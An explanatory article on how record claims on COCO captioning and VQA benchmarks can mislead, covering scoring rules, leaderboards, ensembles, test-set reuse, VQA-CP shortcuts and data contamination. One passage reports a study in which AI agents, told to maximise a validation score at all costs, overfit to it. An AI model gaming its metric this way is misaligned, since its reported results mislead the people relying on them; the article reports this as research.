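# State-of-the-art claims on image captioning and visual question answering benchmarks, and how leaderboard results can mislead

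## The two benchmarks and what a record claim asserts

Image captioning is the task of producing a sentence that describes a picture. Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about a picture, such as "How many bikes are there?" or "Is this pizza vegetarian?" Both the question and the answer are in ordinary language. Since 2015, researchers have compared systems on the two tasks using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The best-known benchmarks are COCO Captions for captioning and the VQA dataset for question answering. The second version of the VQA dataset, VQA v2, came into use in 2017.

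A record claim, or state-of-the-art claim, is a statement that a system has the highest score yet reported on a benchmark. It usually takes up one line of an abstract or press release, with the benchmark's name and the score. Readers tend to conclude that the system understands pictures better than its predecessors. That conclusion may be right, but it depends on facts that the line leaves out, beginning with how people made the benchmark.

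### COCO Captions

The photographs come from Microsoft's Common Objects in Context (COCO) collection. Its makers wanted pictures of several objects in their natural surroundings, so they searched Flickr for pairs of objects from 80 categories and for various types of scene. Chen, Fang and colleagues then had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, write the captions, as described in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015). Workers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, and could not begin with "There is". They also had to leave out unimportant details, proper names, anything a person in the picture might be saying and anything that might have happened before or after.

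These rules determine what counts as a good caption on the benchmark, because the scoring program compares a system's output with the human sentences, called reference captions, which plainly describe what is visible. A system that correctly named the tennis player, or correctly guessed that the match was nearly over, would produce a caption less like the references and probably lose points.

The dataset's training split has 82,783 images with 413,915 captions, the validation split (for tuning) has 40,504 images with 202,520 captions, and the test split has 40,775 images with 379,249 captions. Most images have five captions, but the test split averages more because Chen and colleagues gathered 40 for each of 5,000 randomly chosen test images. They did so because many automatic scores agree better with human judgement when there are more reference captions. A COCO result can therefore be based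 on five references ("c5") or forty ("c40"), and the same captions get a different score under each.

Anyone can download the test images, but the organisers keep the reference captions private. A team uploads its system's captions to an evaluation server, which scores them against the references. Chen and colleagues wrote that this arrangement is meant to reduce the risk of systems overfitting to the test and to eliminate small differences between implementations of the same score. Most record claims cite CIDEr, which counts word sequences shared with the references and gives rarer sequences more weight. The server computes a variant called CIDEr-D. Papers report the score multiplied by 100, but it is not a percentage and often exceeds 100.

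Many papers also report results on the Karpathy split, an unofficial division of the public images and captions. It pools the official training and validation images, then assigns 113,287 to training, 5,000 to validation and 5,000 to testing. Researchers can score their own models on it because all the captions are public.

### VQA and VQA v2

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed visual question answering partly because they were dissatisfied with captioning. They noted that a system could generate reasonable captions from a coarse understanding of the scene and statistics about which words follow which, and that scoring captions automatically was an unsolved problem. Questions require specific information, and short answers are easy to check.

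The visual question answering dataset has three questions for each of 204,721 COCO images, 614,163 in all. Mechanical Turk workers wrote the questions. They were told that a smart robot could already recognise objects, scenes, expressions and colours, and were asked to stump it with a question that any person looking at the picture could answer easily. Ten other workers answered each question with a brief phrase. About 89% of the answers were a single word.

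Many answers in the first version were easy to guess from the wording of the question. To counter this, Goyal, Khot and colleagues built VQA v2, described in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016). For each image, question and answer, they showed a worker 24 similar images and asked for one on which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen image. This produced pairs of similar images with the same question but different answers, so a system that ignores the image cannot answer both correctly.

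The pairing is incomplete. Workers found no suitable picture among the 24 for 22% of the questions. For example, "What color is the banana?" is hard to pair because nearly every banana is yellow. In about 9% of cases, the majority answer among the ten new answers was the same as before. The finished dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, with about 443,000 for training, 214,000 for validation and 453,000 for testing.

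The organisers divide the VQA test data further into four splits. Test-dev is for debugging. Test-standard is for comparisons in papers and for the public leaderboard, which ranks systems by score. Test-challenge is used to decide the winners of the annual competition, and the organisers hold back test-reserve to check for overfitting. If a score is labelled only "VQA v2 test", readers can't tell which split it comes from.

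### How VQA accuracy works

People disagree about answers, so the scoring rule gives partial credit. The basic formula of Agrawal and colleagues is

accuracy = min(number of people who gave the answer / 3, 1).

An answer that three people gave would get full marks under this formula, and many papers describe the score this way. The official program instead leaves out each of the ten people in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. VQA's *Results Format Overview* gives consistency with human accuracy as the reason. A person's answer can only be compared with those of the other nine people, so a machine's answer is also compared with nine at a time.

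If n of the ten people gave the answer, then n of the subsets leave out one of those people and contain n − 1 matches. The other 10 − n subsets contain all n matches. The average is

accuracy(n) = [n × min((n − 1)/3, 1) + (10 − n) × min(n/3, 1)] / 10.

| People who gave the answer | Subsets that omit one of them | Remaining subsets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 subset at 0 | 9 subsets at 1/3 | 0.3 |
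| 2 | 2 subsets at 1/3 | 8 subsets at 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 subsets at 2/3 | 7 subsets at 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4 subsets at 1 | 6 subsets at 1 | 1 |

*The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (2018) lists the same four values for the official tool, and the scoring script (Hugging Face hosts a copy) follows the same steps. An answer therefore needs to match those of at least four of the ten people to get full marks.

If five people call a wall "white", three call it "tan" and two call it "off-white", a system scores 1 for answering "white", 0.9 for "tan", 0.6 for "off-white" and 0 for "cream". Answers must match exactly after the scoring program converts everything to lower case, turns number words into digits, and strips articles and most punctuation.

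Overall accuracy combines full and partial credit, so a score of 70 does not mean that the system answered 70% of the questions correctly. Even a perfect system may be unable to score 100, because when ten people gave ten different answers to a question, the best possible score on that question is 0.3.

### Where people keep the records

An evaluation server offers the most controlled comparison, because every entry faces the same hidden answers and scoring code. But its public leaderboard is not a complete list of results. Under the rules for the 2017 challenge (VQA, 2017), a team had to tick a box for its result to appear, and it could enter privately and stay off the public ranking until after the deadline. The number of leaderboards also grew. By the fifth challenge, VQA (2020) was asking authors to compare their test-standard scores with three leaderboards, from 2017, 2018 and 2019.

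Results also appear in tables in papers, where the researchers presenting a new system choose which rival systems to list. They usually copy the rivals' scores from earlier papers. On the Karpathy split they also run the scoring themselves, so no outside party has to handle the outputs.

Aggregator sites collect scores from many papers into one ranking per benchmark. For years the main one was Papers with Code, founded in 2018 and part of Facebook's AI division from 2019. It closed on 24 July 2025, according to a Coursera article. A day later Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced a partnership with Meta to replace it. The old address now leads to Hugging Face's Trending Papers, a feed of popular papers with links to their code.

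Hugging Face's rankings replace only part of Papers with Code. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, point out that Papers with Code accepted results from anywhere, whereas Hugging Face requires a model to be public on its own platform and to work with its evaluation software. Its rankings therefore leave out a record from a closed system, or from a 2017 paper whose authors never uploaded a model there. López-Moreno and colleagues also write that historical benchmark tables disappeared with the site and that the loss is not fully recoverable. Their claim about the tables seems too strong because, although the tables are no longer updated, Coursera reports that a static archive containing them is still free to download.

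Other sites have since taken up the work. In May 2026, Niels (2026), a Hugging Face engineer, reported on the first week of paperswithcode.co in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*. The revived site then held about 3,000 results and used AI to fill in details of submitted papers. In November 2026, Ritzert (2026) called it the best-known leaderboard in machine learning in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*. Ritzert, who built a similar site for a different field, warns that such a site may merge incompatible results into one ranking, and that even people find it hard to tell whether two results are compatible.

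Both visual benchmarks supply examples. Papers With Code 2's *Image Captioning on COCO Captions*, a page that a separate community site built from the old archive, ranks systems by BLEU-1, a score based on single words shared with the references. It has columns for extra training data, paper, date and code, but none for the split or for whether the score belongs to one model or several. Wizwand, another aggregator, gives four different ranks to one and the same VQA paper, the winner of the 2017 challenge:

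| Name of the list | Score shown | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 (test-dev) | 69.87 | 706 |
| VQA v2 (test-std) | none | 486 |
| VQA 2.0 (val) | 63.2 | 143 |
| VQAv2 (test) | 70.34 | 82 |

The 70.34 is the test-standard score listed under a vaguer name, and the list with the proper name shows no score. A single network scored 63.2, and a combination of thirty networks produced the two higher figures. None of the four ranks reliably shows how the system compares with others, and the difference between 82nd and 706th probably has more to do with which label later papers used than with the system itself.

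The aggregators also provide some evidence that record claims on COCO captioning have become less common. The newest entry in the Papers With Code 2 table dates from August 2022, almost three years before the original site closed. This evidence is weak because BLEU-1 had become less popular as a headline score, and later papers may not have reported it.

### Four things that "best" can mean

The 2017 winner is a useful example for distinguishing claims that sound alike. In July of that year, the team's institute, the Australian Centre for Visual Technologies, announced the result in a blog post titled *We're number one in VQA 2.0* (2017). The post names the team members and links to the leaderboard but gives no score, and the leaderboard's ranking changes as new submissions arrive.

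"First in the challenge" means that a system ranked highest among the entries to that challenge. Entries for the 2017 challenge closed on 30 June, and the organisers ranked them on the test-challenge split. The claim stays true even if later systems score higher, but it doesn't cover systems whose makers did not enter.

A claim to be "top of the leaderboard" is true as of a particular date and covers only the entries that teams chose to make public. On VQA, it refers to results on test-standard. The winning team's score of 70.34, for example, comes from the test-standard leaderboard as of 8 August 2017, more than five weeks after the challenge closed. The challenge was decided on different test questions, but the win and the score often appear in one sentence, as though 70.34 were the winning score.

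"Highest reported" is the widest of the four because it covers every result anyone has made public, so one overlooked paper with a higher score refutes it. Its scope is also unclear, since some authors compare only with published papers, while others include anonymous leaderboard entries with no description of the method.

"Best single model" excludes ensembles, which combine the outputs of several trained models into one answer. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the companion paper on the winning system, shows how much this matters. The team trained thirty copies of the same network that differed only in their seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. For each question, they added up the scores the copies gave each candidate answer and chose the answer with the highest total. The ensemble scored 70.34 on test-standard,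 compared with 65.67 for a single network.

Four rival entries in the same table scored between 65.71 and 68.09, so the single network would have ranked below all of them. The rivals did not necessarily have better single models, because some of their entries may also have been ensembles, and the table does not show which. The thirty networks took first place only as an ensemble, so anyone who wanted the record performance would have had to run all thirty on every question.

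### The 2018 attention paper

The same system was behind one of two well-known record claims in a 2018 paper by Anderson, He and colleagues, *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*. The paper changed how a network selects the parts of a picture to use. Earlier systems mostly divided the picture into a uniform grid and weighted each cell. Anderson and colleagues first ran an object detector to propose regions that contain something of note (the bottom-up step). Their network then weighted those regions according to the question or the words of the caption it had written so far (the top-down step).

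According to the abstract, the results on the COCO test server "establish a new state-of-the-art for the task", with a CIDEr score of 117.9 and top values on two other caption metrics, and the same approach took first place in the 2017 VQA Challenge. This is fairly precise for a record claim, since it names the server. But the abstract does not state how many reference captions were used to compute the 117.9, whether one model or several produced it, what the training optimized, or how the system performs on the Karpathy split, where most captioning papers make their comparisons. The body of the paper includes all of these details and reports four CIDEr scores for essentially one design.

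| CIDEr | Test images | References per image | Models | Final training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117.9 | COCO server | 5 | ensemble of 4 | CIDEr |
| 120.5 | COCO server | 40 | ensemble of 4 | CIDEr |
| 120.1 | Karpathy split | 5 | 1 | CIDEr |
| 113.5 | Karpathy split | 5 | 1 | predicting the next word |

The number of references matters when comparing systems. The closest published rival on the server scored 116 with five references and 118 with forty, so the new system led by 1.9 points with five and by 2.5 with forty. Comparing the five-reference score of 117.9 in the abstract with the rival's forty-reference score of 118 would wrongly suggest that there was no record. Comparing the new system's forty-reference score with the rival's five-reference score would inflate the lead to 4.5.

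The training objective makes a larger difference. A captioning network normally learns to predict the next word of a human caption. Anderson and colleagues added a stage in which the network generates captions, the CIDEr formula scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score better than the network's current output. The network was therefore trained on the same formula that later ranked it. This stage raised the single model's score on the Karpathy split from 113.5 to 120.1. The 6.6-point gain is more than three times the lead over the nearest published rival on the server. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different test images, but the system would very likely not have held the record without the extra stage. The practice was open and already established, and Anderson and colleagues took it from a rival system.

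The body of the paper gives other conditions. For the server entry, the team trained on the official training and validation images together, about 123,000 in total, which the server's rules allow. They state that on 18 July 2017 their entry beat every other submission to the server, published or not. For VQA, they again added the validation data, along with about 485,000 questions and answers from another dataset, Visual Genome.

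In full, the captioning claim is roughly that on 18 July 2017, four models whose final training objective was CIDEr together scored 117.9 against five references, higher than any other submission on the COCO server. This is consistent with the abstract, and Anderson and colleagues hid none of it. But aggregator tables and the related-work sections of later papers repeat the short version without these details, which can mislead readers.

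The body of the paper also contains better evidence that attention to objects helps than the record score of 117.9, which shows who was ahead that July. Anderson and colleagues trained a version of their captioning system with an ordinary grid in place of the detected regions. On the Karpathy split, with single models, using regions instead of the grid raised the score from 105.4 to 113.5 before the CIDEr stage and from 111.1 to 120.1 after it, gains of about eight and nine points. This comparison keeps most other things equal, whereas a place on a leaderboard reflects the idea, the ensemble, the training data and the tuning all at once.

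### The record claim as an argument

The step from "this system has the highest score" to "this system is the best yet at describing pictures, or at answering questions about them" is an argument, and its premises can be written down:

1. The score comes from test items that the system's makers did not use to build or tune it, and it refers to the same split and scoring rule as the scores beside it.
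2. The training data contained neither the test pictures and their answers nor near copies of them.
3. The comparison includes the strongest earlier systems, and these had similar data, tuning and computing power.
4. The margin is larger than chance differences between training runs would produce, and larger than what a team could gain by trying many versions and reporting the best.
5. A higher score goes with better captions or answers, as a person would judge them.
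6. The test items cannot be answered well without the picture.
7. The ability carries over from these photographs, questions and instructions to the situations in which people would use the system.

The first four premises support a narrow conclusion, that the new system does better than earlier ones on this benchmark. They concern procedure, and a careful team can largely meet them. For instance, the COCO server keeps its test set private, which satisfies much of the first premise. The last three are needed to infer from a better benchmark result that the system is better at the ability being tested. The team making the claim can't ensure that these hold, however careful it is, because they depend on how other people built the test years before. A claim can fail at either stage. A system might have a large, real lead on questions that hardly require the picture, or it might be a real advance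 whose reported margin is mostly noise.

Some premises are also easier for an outsider to check than others. Readers can usually find the split and the number of references in the paper, but often not the makeup of the training data or the number of versions the team tried before submitting one.

Authors do not always assert the broad conclusion. Teney and colleagues, writing about the entry that won in 2017, reported that it outperformed all other approaches to date, but in the same discussion they disclaimed any breakthrough and called VQA largely unsolved. They also applied a stricter measure, which counts a VQA v2 pair as correct only if the system answers the question perfectly for both pictures. Performance fell from about 70% to about 35% on that measure, and they considered the lower figure more representative of the state of the field.

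## Which test questions the score comes from

The first premise of a record claim is that the system's makers did not use the test items to build or tune it. A score on a fresh sample of items is a good estimate of how well the system would do on new pictures and questions of the same kind. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, says the test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the work. If researchers instead consult the test set repeatedly and keep the version with the lowest error, that error will understate the version's true error, sometimes substantially.

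The danger depends less on the number of versions than on how the researchers arrived at them. Suppose they finish k systems before scoring any of them on a test set of n items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for this case:

probability that at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n).

With 10,000 test items, we can be 95% confident that a single system's score is within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. To be equally confident about a thousand systems at once, we only need to widen the margin to 2.3 points, so scoring many finished systems is fairly safe.

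The bound no longer holds if researchers look at the first scores before designing the next system, as they normally do. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) draws the same contrast between an experimenter who tests all the models at once and one who uses earlier scores to choose later models. The later models then depend on the test answers, and may fit the quirks of these test items better than they fit new ones. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

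Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how much a contestant can learn from scores alone. Suppose a test has secret yes/no answers. The contestant submits many lists of random answers, and about half of them score slightly above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps those lists and, for each item, submits the answer that most of them give, which combines their small advantages. With 4,000 secret answers and 400 random lists, the combined list should score about 57%, although the contestant has not looked at any test items. On any other items it would score 50%. A team that keeps whichever changes raise its test score does something similar by accident, though in a much milder form.

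### The VQA submission rules

The VQA organisers expected teams to try many versions, so they set aside one split for that purpose and rationed access to the others. The rules in VQA (2017) and VQA (2020) are the same on these points:

| Split | Purpose | Uploads per team | Who sees the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| test-dev | debugging and trying out versions | 10 a day | the team |
| test-standard | comparisons in papers, public leaderboard | 1 a day, 5 in all | the team, and the public if the team agrees or enters the challenge |
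| test-challenge | choosing the winners | 1 a day, 5 in all | everyone, after the deadline |
| test-reserve | checking for overfitting | no separate uploads | the organisers |

Teams may not open extra accounts for the same project to get around the limits, though a group with two papers on unrelated methods may submit both. In 2017, the test servers opened on 26 April and the challenge closed on 30 June, so a team could collect up to 660 test-dev scores but make only five uploads to the phases that counted. The organisers therefore require papers to report test-standard accuracy. A record claim that cites only test-dev relies on the split meant for trial and error.

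Teams never see their scores on test-reserve, so they cannot tune their systems to it, even by accident. If a method's test-standard score differs substantially from its test-reserve score, the organisers treat this as a "red-flag" and investigate. The rules don't specify how large a difference counts as substantial. The organisers also never publish the reserve scores, so outsiders cannot check how much teams have tuned their systems to test-standard.

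Outsiders can check whether a model was tuned too closely to test-dev by comparing its scores on test-dev and test-standard. The ensemble that won in 2017 scored 69.87 on test-dev and 70.34 on test-standard, which shows no sign of such tuning. This is weak evidence, since one split may have slightly easier questions.

The organisers also had to decide which of a team's entries to rank. In May 2016 a contestant asked on the competition's forum whether a team's best or last submission would count (kiblee, 2016, *Challenge Scores*). The organisers said they would rank the entry with the highest test-dev accuracy. This puzzled kiblee, who had understood test-dev to be for debugging. Another contestant objected that teams could submit to test-dev without limit and so overfit to it. The organisers answered that they would use test-dev only to select the entry, and test-challenge to rank it. They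 repeated this rule in June, in a thread daylen (2016) had opened about server trouble.

The organisers' answer seems right. If they had picked each team's best entry by its test-challenge score, every team's result would have included some luck. Choosing on one split and ranking on another avoids this. A team that had overfitted to test-dev would probably have hurt its own result, because the organisers would have selected its most overfitted entry and then scored it on different questions.

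### COCO's server and the Karpathy split

The COCO captioning server also keeps its answers private and, as Chen and colleagues explain, limits each user to a fixed number of submissions. Teams must upload captions for both the validation and test images. For the validation results, the organisers ask teams to use the validation data only for tuning.

The Karpathy split has no such protection. Its answers are public, so a team can score every version of its system, and readers must rely on the team to report how often it did so. Captioning papers often treat the two as a pair. For example, *Improving Image Captioning by Leveraging Intra- and Inter-layer Global Representation* (2020) calls the server "online evaluation" and the Karpathy split "offline testing". But the same trained model can't always be used for both. The 2018 attention system's server entry, for instance, used models trained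 on all of the public images and captions, including the Karpathy test set. A Karpathy score for those models would be worthless, so the team had to train others.

*Meshed-Memory Transformer for Image Captioning* (2019) allows a cleaner comparison because it reports results on both the Karpathy split and the server for the same four-model ensemble, trained only on the Karpathy training images. The ensemble's CIDEr score was 134.5 on the Karpathy split. On the server it was 129.3 with five reference captions and 132.1 with forty. The number of references matters even more for BLEU-4, a score based on shared sequences of up to four words. The ensemble's BLEU-4 score was 40.5 on the Karpathy split, 39.7 on the server with five references and 72.8 with forty.

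The 5.2-point drop in CIDEr with five references is larger than the system's lead over the best rival ensemble, which was 2.5 points on the Karpathy split and 1.4 on the server. If a reader compared the system's Karpathy score with the best rival's server score, the lead would appear to be 6.6 points.

Subtracting a fixed amount from every Karpathy score would not solve the problem, because the drop varies from system to system. The paper's tables give both scores for several rivals:

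| System | CIDEr, Karpathy split | CIDEr, server (5 references) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-LSTM | 128.7 (2 models) | 125.3 | 3.4 |
| SGAE | 129.1 (2 models) | 123.8 | 5.3 |
| GCN-LSTM+HIP | 130.6 (2 models) | 127.9 | 2.7 |
| AoANet | 132.0 (4 models) | 126.9 | 5.1 |
| Meshed-Memory Transformer | 134.5 (4 models) | 129.3 | 5.2 |

SGAE scores higher than GCN-LSTM on the Karpathy split but lower on the server. The order of AoANet and GCN-LSTM+HIP also reverses. Some of this may be because a rival team used more models or more training data for its server entry.

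That explanation does not work for the Meshed-Memory Transformer, whose two scores come from the same models. The server's images may be harder to caption. CIDEr's rarity weights also depend on the collection, so the same caption can score differently in another collection. Years of tuning on the Karpathy images may have contributed too, but these figures can't separate that effect from the other causes.

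### The Ladder

The VQA and COCO organisers limited how often a team could ask for a score. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, does the same and also rounds the scores a little. Blum and Hardt proposed a different safeguard, the Ladder, which limits what a team can learn from each score.

Under the Ladder, the server keeps a record of the best score so far and privately compares each new submission's score with it. If the new score is better by more than a set step, the server publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the old record. With a step of one point and a record of 70, a submission that scores 70.6 gets the reply "70", and so does one that scores 52. A contestant therefore cannot tell which random lists did slightly better than chance, which makes the voting attack much less effective.

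The proof relies on counting the possible histories of a competition. Since scores run from 0 to 1, the record can rise only about 1/step times. Contestants learn about the hidden answers only from which submissions raised the record and the values published for them. There are few enough such histories that the bound for systems fixed in advance can cover every system that could have arisen. The error of the published record is therefore at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), however contestants choose their k submissions. Under the voting attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows like √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n).

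A good step is hard to choose in advance, so they also give a version that sets it from the statistical uncertainty in the difference between the two submissions. They simulated the attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels. Kaggle's method greatly overrated the attacker's final submission, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method, with only a few nearby entries in the top ten changing places.

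That contest had little overfitting to begin with. Blum and Hardt suggest a reason why this might be common. If researchers use the test set only to check whether a new system is well above the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder.

### How much harm reuse has done

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested for adaptive overfitting on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. Both benchmarks test whether a system can name the main object in a picture. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for each, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a wide range of existing models on them. Accuracy was lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

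The pattern across models suggests that the drop, despite its size, has a cause other than overfitting. Later models had more years of tuning behind them, so if tuning to the old images explained their gains, much of those gains should have vanished on the new ones. Instead, each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the order of the models hardly changed.

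Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To test how much the choice of images matters, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how often human workers had matched the pictures to their labels. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the most similar match rates, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the pictures workers chose most often. They acknowledge that their method would have missed overfitting if it had lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

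Kaggle's competitions help to close that gap. The company randomly splits each hidden test set into a public part, which produces scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the result, so the two parts should be equally hard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions, 34 of which used plain accuracy as the score. In all but five of those 34, the average difference was within about two points, and those five had either very small test sets or a split that was not properly random. The top tenth of submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically under one point. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of competitions, describes findings like these as deeply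 surprising.

This is good evidence that ordinary reuse rarely ruins a ranking, but it comes from classification tasks. Roelofs and colleagues left open whether competitions on CodaLab and EvalAI, the platforms that hosted the COCO and VQA servers, behave the same way. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. VQA v2's test set is far larger, but the Karpathy split has only 5,000 test images.

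When a test's answers are public, teams can choose their settings by test score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect. They trained 36,000 models, using eight networks on each of five image and text classification benchmarks, with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. For each network, they compared the settings that did best on validation data with those that did best on the test data. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by an average of 0.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the network and benchmark.

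When all eight networks were tuned on the test data, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one pair of neighbours swapped places on each of the other two. Tuning only one network this way let it overtake at least one rival that would otherwise have beaten it in 18 of the 40 combinations of network and benchmark. A ranking on the Karpathy split may therefore survive if every team tunes on the test images to the same degree, but readers can't tell whether they did. Fregonara and colleagues also tried only 30 random settings per run, and a team that adjusts its system step by step could gain more.

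The developer's aim matters as well. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied AI agents that design and train models on their own, using eight datasets. In one experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best, a one-bit version of the Ladder. They did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, they overfit. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used.

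### VQA-CP

Reuse did spoil one visual question answering benchmark, VQA-CP (the "CP" stands for "changing priors"). A system that guesses answers from the wording of the questions will do well whenever the test answers follow the same pattern as the training answers. Researchers therefore built VQA-CP by redistributing VQA v2 questions between training and testing. They sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, such as "Is there a", then grouped them by type and answer. They assigned the groups at random to training or testing, while making sure that most words in the test questions also occurred in training. As a result, an answer that is common for one type of question in training is usually rare in the test, so a system that relies on the wording will do badly.

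*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers were using VQA-CP in ways that defeated its purpose. ("Out-of-distribution" means that the test data follow a different pattern from the training data.) Most published methods relied on knowing how the dataset was built. If the common answer in training was "no", a method could score higher by answering "yes" in the test, and many did this, by design or as a side effect.

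To show how well a program could score with this knowledge alone, Teney, Kafle and colleagues wrote one that ignores the picture and uses only the question's opening words. It counts how often each answer occurs in training for that type of question, then picks an answer at random, giving rarer answers a higher probability. Suppose "yes" makes up 90% of the training answers for one type of question and 10% of the test answers, and the rest are "no". The program answers "no" 90% of the time and is right on 82% of the test questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

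The results on the VQA-CP test set, in per cent, include a standard network based on the 2018 attention system:

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention network | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 |
| Best of nine published results, column by column | 72.78 | 31.12 | 47.24 | 52.01 |
| Random guessing by training frequency | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 10.44 |
| Random guessing, inverted | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 |
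| Attention network, top answer removed | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 40.61 |

Inverted guessing beat every published method by more than 10 points on yes/no questions and by 18 on number questions. It scored almost nothing on all other questions. A yes/no question has only two likely answers, and the program considered only 1, 2 and 3 for numbers, so reversing the frequencies often gives the right answer. The other questions have about 1,100 candidate answers, and knowing that the common ones are unlikely does little to identify the correct one.

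The last row of the table shows a similar trick, in which Teney, Kafle and colleagues blocked a trained network from giving its highest-scoring answer. Its yes/no accuracy nearly doubled, while its accuracy on the other questions fell by half.

Researchers also chose their models by test score. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and questions held back from the training data would follow the training pattern, so most teams used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Both choices had a very large effect on yes/no and number questions. Random guessing could beat a trained network on these questions, so a team that stopped training at the best test score might pick a network that had barely begun to learn.

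This helps to explain why VQA-CP suffered when ImageNet and the Kaggle competitions mostly did not. In an ordinary benchmark, the training and test data follow the same pattern, so settings that suit one usually suit the other. In VQA-CP, the best settings for the test data can be very different from those for the training data, and even a little knowledge of the test answers helps a lot. A private server would have made it harder to choose models by test score, but it would not have stopped anyone from exploiting the published description of how the split was made.

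Teams checked that their methods still worked on ordinary questions, but they retrained them on VQA v2 first. Its makers had balanced the answers, so reversing the answer frequencies does little harm there. On yes/no questions, inverted guessing scored 64.11 after this retraining, slightly below the 65.55 of ordinary random guessing. Teney, Kafle and colleagues instead held back 8,000 VQA-CP training questions and tested the same program on those, without retraining. Inverted guessing then scored 55.36 and ordinary guessing 70.10, so the usual check had hidden most of the loss in accuracy.

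They recommend making this second kind of check standard, by testing one model with one set of settings on both the held-back questions and the VQA-CP test. They also recommend tuning baselines as carefully as the new method and averaging small improvements over several training runs. For future benchmarks, they suggest several test sets that differ from the training data in different ways and to different degrees, so that a method cannot succeed by exploiting one known reversal.

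They also advise researchers to judge methods on the "other" questions alone, because guessing hardly helps there. This makes the progress on VQA-CP look much smaller. The published method with the best overall score, 52.01, led the standard attention network by 13 points overall but by only 3 points on the "other" questions, where it scored 46.97.

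## Test pictures and answers that were in the training data

A team can follow every rule about uploads and tuning and still report a score on items its model was trained on. This problem, called contamination, occurs when the training data contains test items or near copies of them. Unlike tuning on the test set, which requires repeated scoring, contamination can happen without the team's knowledge when it downloads a dataset or a large part of the web.

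Contamination takes several forms, depending on what leaked. A model may have trained on a test picture with different labels, such as object names or another dataset's questions. Those labels don't include the test answers, but they may contain clues to them. The model may also have trained on the test question and its answer. These are text, so they can leak into a language model before anyone trains it on pictures. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, call a leak of text alone "unimodal" and one that includes the picture "cross-modal". The training data may also contain a near copy of the picture from the web, such as a resized version or one in another format. COCO's photographs came from Flickr, so the originals were online before the benchmark existed.

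### How COCO pictures spread to other datasets

Until about 2020, test pictures got into training data mainly because other datasets reused COCO pictures. Visual Genome, for example, has detailed labels for 108,000 images, about 51,000 of which are also in COCO. Anderson and colleagues trained the object detector of their 2018 system on Visual Genome. They kept COCO test pictures out of the detector's training data by making sure that any shared image was in the same split of both datasets.

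Later teams often downloaded the output of an already trained detector instead of training their own, so their results also depended on that detector's training data. GQA, a question-answering dataset built on Visual Genome images, offers such output, known as features, for download. Its organisers at Stanford warn that these features may produce "false" scores on GQA's validation set, because the detector was trained on all of Visual Genome, including pictures from that set. They consider the features safe to use on the test-dev, test and challenge splits, and recommend test-dev for development.

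Lu, Goswami and colleagues (2019), in *12-in-1*, measured the overlap among twelve datasets on which they wanted to train one model. Every test picture in their COCO task, finding the image that matches a caption, also appeared in the training or validation data of VQA v2. Visual Genome's questions covered 43% of these pictures and GQA's covered 33%. They explain that a model that has learned to find the "blue striped ball" in a picture has an unfair advantage when it is tested on the striped ball's colour. VQA v2's own test pictures appeared in none of the other datasets' training or validation data.

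They then removed every test picture from the training data of all twelve tasks, which reduced the data by about 11% on average. When they trained a separate model for each task, the average score fell from 67.25 to 67.03. This fall reflects the loss of training data rather than the removal of contamination, because each task's dataset had never contained its own test pictures, and the removed pictures came from other tasks' tests. The experiment therefore does not measure how much a leak would have raised the scores of a model trained on all twelve tasks together.

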